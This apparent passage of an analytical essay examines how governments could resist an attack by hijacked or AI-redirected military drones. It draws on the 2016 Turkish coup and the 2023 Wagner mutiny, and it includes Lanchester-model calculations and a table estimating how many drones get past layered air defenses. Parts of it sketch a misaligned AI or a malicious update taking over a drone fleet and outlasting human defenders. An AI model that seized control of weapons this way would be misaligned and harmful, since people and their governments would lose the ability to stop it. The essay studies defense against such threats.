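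Loyal forces apparently shot down no jets, though a loyal F-16 reportedly destroyed an attack helicopter. Pilots sent after a rebel tanker plane held their fire, probably because it was flying over homes. Early in the morning, loyal jets, probably F-4s from Eskişehir, bombed the main runway at Akıncı.

Some of the most useful measures needed no weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *The critical moment that changed the tide* reports that the air force commander, General Abidin Ünal, told all units to ignore the rebel-held operations center in Ankara and obey only Eskişehir. He also had a colonel cut the Ankara center's electricity, computers and telephones, so the plotters could not detect flights or give them orders. Arabian Aerospace reports that civilians at Kayseri blocked the runway with their vehicles to keep transport planes on the ground. Eight transports did leave Kayseri to collect rebel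 troops and equipment, but by 2 a.m. seven of them had failed to land at their target bases.

Ground-based air defenses hardly appear in these accounts. Loyal fighters helped end the attacks, but they arrived after the rebels had bombed the capital and the government had retaken Istanbul's main airport.

### Russia, June 2023

In Russia, the mutineers were the ones with effective air defenses. On June 24, 2023, the Wagner Group, a mercenary company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without apparent opposition and sent a column of an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 men toward Moscow. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men in the mutiny in total, but British intelligence reportedly estimated 8,000.

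Wagner shot down at least one Russian military helicopter and an Il-22M, an airborne command post of which Russia had only twelve. At least 13 Russian servicemen died. Defense analysts at Janes added up the crews of all the equipment Wagner reportedly destroyed and estimated that the toll could be as high as 29.

Wagner's gunners had little trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, even though they were firing at their own country's aircraft. The column seems to have had no air support, so the gunners could treat anything overhead as hostile. Loyal forces could do the same if they grounded their own drones.

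Russian aircraft did not stop the column. Prigozhin called off the march that evening under a deal brokered by Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko. The mutiny supports Forethought's argument, since a few thousand men drove most of the way to the capital while nearly all of Russia's huge military stayed out of the fight. It also shows that ordinary air defenses can work against the aircraft of the state that supplied them. But the mutineers were the ones operating those defenses, and an attacker that captured such weapons could use them to protect its drone bases.

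### What would change with machines

Rebel pilots can hesitate out of conscience or doubt. The Irish Times' *Rebel jets had Erdogan’s aircraft in their sights* reports a former Turkish officer's claim that two rebel F-16s locked their radars on President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's plane. "Why they didn't fire is a mystery," the officer said. Conscience may have stopped them, but The Aviationist doubts that they had a lock and notes that Erdoğan's plane was using an airliner's call sign, so the pilots may have feared hitting the wrong aircraft. Radio records in Hürriyet Daily News' *July 15 and the Akıncı base (15)* show another rebel pilot checking with the base about his orders to shoot. Other pilots bombed Ankara, so hesitation was an unreliable safeguard even with people.

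A redirected drone would not refuse an order on moral grounds, though a false call sign might still mislead it. Drones still under the government's control would follow orders just as readily, which might have saved Turkey's government some of those six hours. The attacker probably gains more, because it chooses when to begin and may need to control the drones for only a few minutes.

Pilots also get tired. Drones don't, but a small quadcopter's battery runs out long before a pilot would need sleep.

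The absence of defectors could matter more. The Venezuelan government got its two F-16s because two pilots at a captured base refused to join the rebels. In Turkey, an officer at Diyarbakır refused a general's telephoned order to open the runway. Identical copies of a program would probably not divide this way, because if one accepted a false order, the others would too. Loyal engineers might not get back any drones until they regained control of the software, but they could then bring back all of them at once, which no appeal to pilots could do.

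Rebels also give up when they think they have lost, as Visconti did when he boarded a plane to Peru. A drone with stored orders would keep attacking after its commander had fled. A human usurper might call off the drones in exchange for a pardon, but it is harder to know what a misaligned AI would accept.

The need for ground crews still protects governments, and would stop doing so only if machines took over their work. Turkey's rebels had to get fuel from tanker aircraft, and at least two and perhaps four of the air force's seven tankers took part, according to the University of Plymouth's *The Post-Coup Purge of Turkey's Air Force* (2016).

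Another weakness in the comparison is the number of aircraft. Two F-16s could do a lot against waves of about a dozen slow aircraft. If each fired 15 cannon bursts before landing to rearm, as Ukrainian pilots do, the pair could shoot at no more than 30 drones per flight.

### Striking the bases

Loyal forces in both Venezuela and Turkey attacked the rebels' air bases as well as their aircraft in flight. Loyal Venezuelan jets and two frigates had also attacked a rebel naval base in June 1962, and the rebels there surrendered the next morning. In the Philippines, a loyal squadron commander, Danilo Atienza, died on December 1, 1989, while attacking an airfield that coup plotters had taken.

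Attacking the base where hostile drones are kept can protect parliament more than adding guns around the building. In the earlier saturation example, a site that could engage only 50 of 200 drones at 80% accuracy let 160 through. If loyal forces destroyed 150 of the drones before takeoff, the site could engage all the remaining 50, and about ten would get through.

Loyal forces would need different targets, however, because a crater in a runway stops an F-16 but not a quadcopter or a drone launched from a truck. They would have to destroy the drones themselves, or the launch rails, warhead stores and chargers. They would at least know where to find them. They could also cut the base's electricity, as Ünal did at the Ankara operations center, and engineers could restore it later.

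Strikes on a state's own bases can kill loyal people. The rebels held Ünal at Akıncı during the night before loyal jets bombed it. A government as confused as Turkey's was might also bomb a loyal base by mistake, which would help the attacker. The attacker can also strike first, as the Venezuelan rebels did at Barquisimeto.

### How much a loyal majority is worth

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed a simple model of combat around the start of the First World War. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and that each destroys enemies at a constant rate, *k*. If *L* is the number of loyal units and *R* the number of redirected ones, their losses over time are

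d*L*/d*t* = −*kR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*kL*

*L*² and *R*² therefore fall at the same rate, so *L*² − *R*² stays constant throughout the fight. This is Lanchester's square law. A side's strength depends on the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose that an attacker redirects 30 of a state's 100 units and the other 70 stay loyal. Then

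√(70² − 30²) = √4,000 ≈ 63

The loyal side destroys all 30 redirected units and loses about seven of its own 70, leaving 63% of the original force. The redirected side would win only if each of its units were more than five times as effective as a loyal one (70² / 30² ≈ 5.4).

Now suppose that the attacker begins with a surprise strike that destroys 60% of the loyal units. That leaves 28 against 30:

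√(30² − 28²) = √116 ≈ 11

The redirected side wins, with about 11 units left. But if shelters and interceptors had saved seven more of the 70 loyal units, cutting the loss from 60% to 50%, the 35 survivors would have beaten the 30 redirected units with 18 left.

In this model, a loyal unit that stays out of the fight contributes no more than a destroyed one. If 42 of the 70 loyal units wait to see who is winning, the other 28 lose, even without a surprise strike. Joining the fight a few at a time is almost as bad. If the 70 arrive in seven groups of ten and each group fights alone, the redirected side destroys them all and has 14 units left. The few battalions that Forethought describes can win in the same way.

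These results are only a guide. The model assumes the two sides have equal weapons, can all reach one another and know who the enemy is. In practice, loyal units might well shoot at each other. The model also fits one-way attack drones badly, because they can't keep firing after they explode. If each drone destroyed one enemy drone and itself, 70 against 30 would leave 40 instead of 63, so the advantage of numbers would be smaller. Many attack drones can't hit other drones at all.

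The attacker could also succeed without destroying the loyal forces. If it killed the cabinet in the first 20 minutes, the 63 surviving units might have no government to obey.

### Four cases

The value of counter-drone defenses depends on how much of the fleet the attacker controls and who runs the bases. The table applies the earlier saturation formula to a government site with two layers of defense. Each layer can engage 50 drones and stops 80% of those. The attacker numbers are illustrative.

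| What the attacker controls | Drones arriving together | Drones stopped | What the defenses add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hijacked unit | 60 | 56 (93%) | A great deal |
| One maker's drones | 135 | 80 (59%) | A great deal, unless the same maker supplies the defenses |
| The whole fleet, with loyal bases and crews | 225 | 80 (36%) | A moderate amount, mostly in the first hour |
| The whole fleet, with automated bases and factories | 900 | 80 (9%) | Little beyond delay |

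If only one unit is hijacked, the defenses could decide the outcome. Loyal crews can treat every drone from that unit's base as hostile, and neighboring units can send interceptors or soldiers. The first strike is still dangerous because it comes before anyone knows which unit has changed sides. A government might also lose if its other units hesitated for six hours, as Turkey's did.

A malicious update from one manufacturer could affect drones at bases all over the country. The table assumes the attacker sends 135 drones to one site, which is 15% of the 900 that could take part in the earlier example of a 200,000-drone order. One company had supplied about 15% of the small drones the Pentagon had received by August. Identification might be easier here than in any of the other cases, because if every drone of a certain model is compromised, defenders can shoot at that model on sight without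 losing any loyal drones.

This advantage disappears if the manufacturer also makes the interceptors or the command software, as Anduril does in the United States. Forethought also warns that separate manufacturers could share a single point of failure if they all relied on AI from one developer. An attack that seemed to involve one maker's drones could then spread to most of the fleet.

If the attacker controls the whole fleet's software but the crews are loyal, the crews might still launch one wave because the orders look genuine. The table divides the 900 drones among four sites, where the defenses stop only about a third of them, and shelters would have to protect people from many of the rest. But the crews would probably refuse to arm a second wave once they learned what the first had hit. The defenses would be useful mainly for keeping enough of the government alive to telephone the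 crews, because soldiers who refuse to fit warheads do more good than interceptors, which may miss.

With automated bases, the same fleet could send 18,000 drones, or 900 to each of 20 sites, and automated factories could replace the losses. Stopping 80 drones at each site would hardly matter, and more interceptors would help only if loyal forces could build them faster than the attacker built drones. No country is known to have armed bases and factories like these on a large scale. If one did, concrete and dispersal would probably protect people for longer than guns or lasers, but only an attack on the bases, the factories or their electricity supply could end the siege. Loyal forces would have to make that attack with crewed aircraft, ground troops or help from an ally, because they would have no drones of their own.
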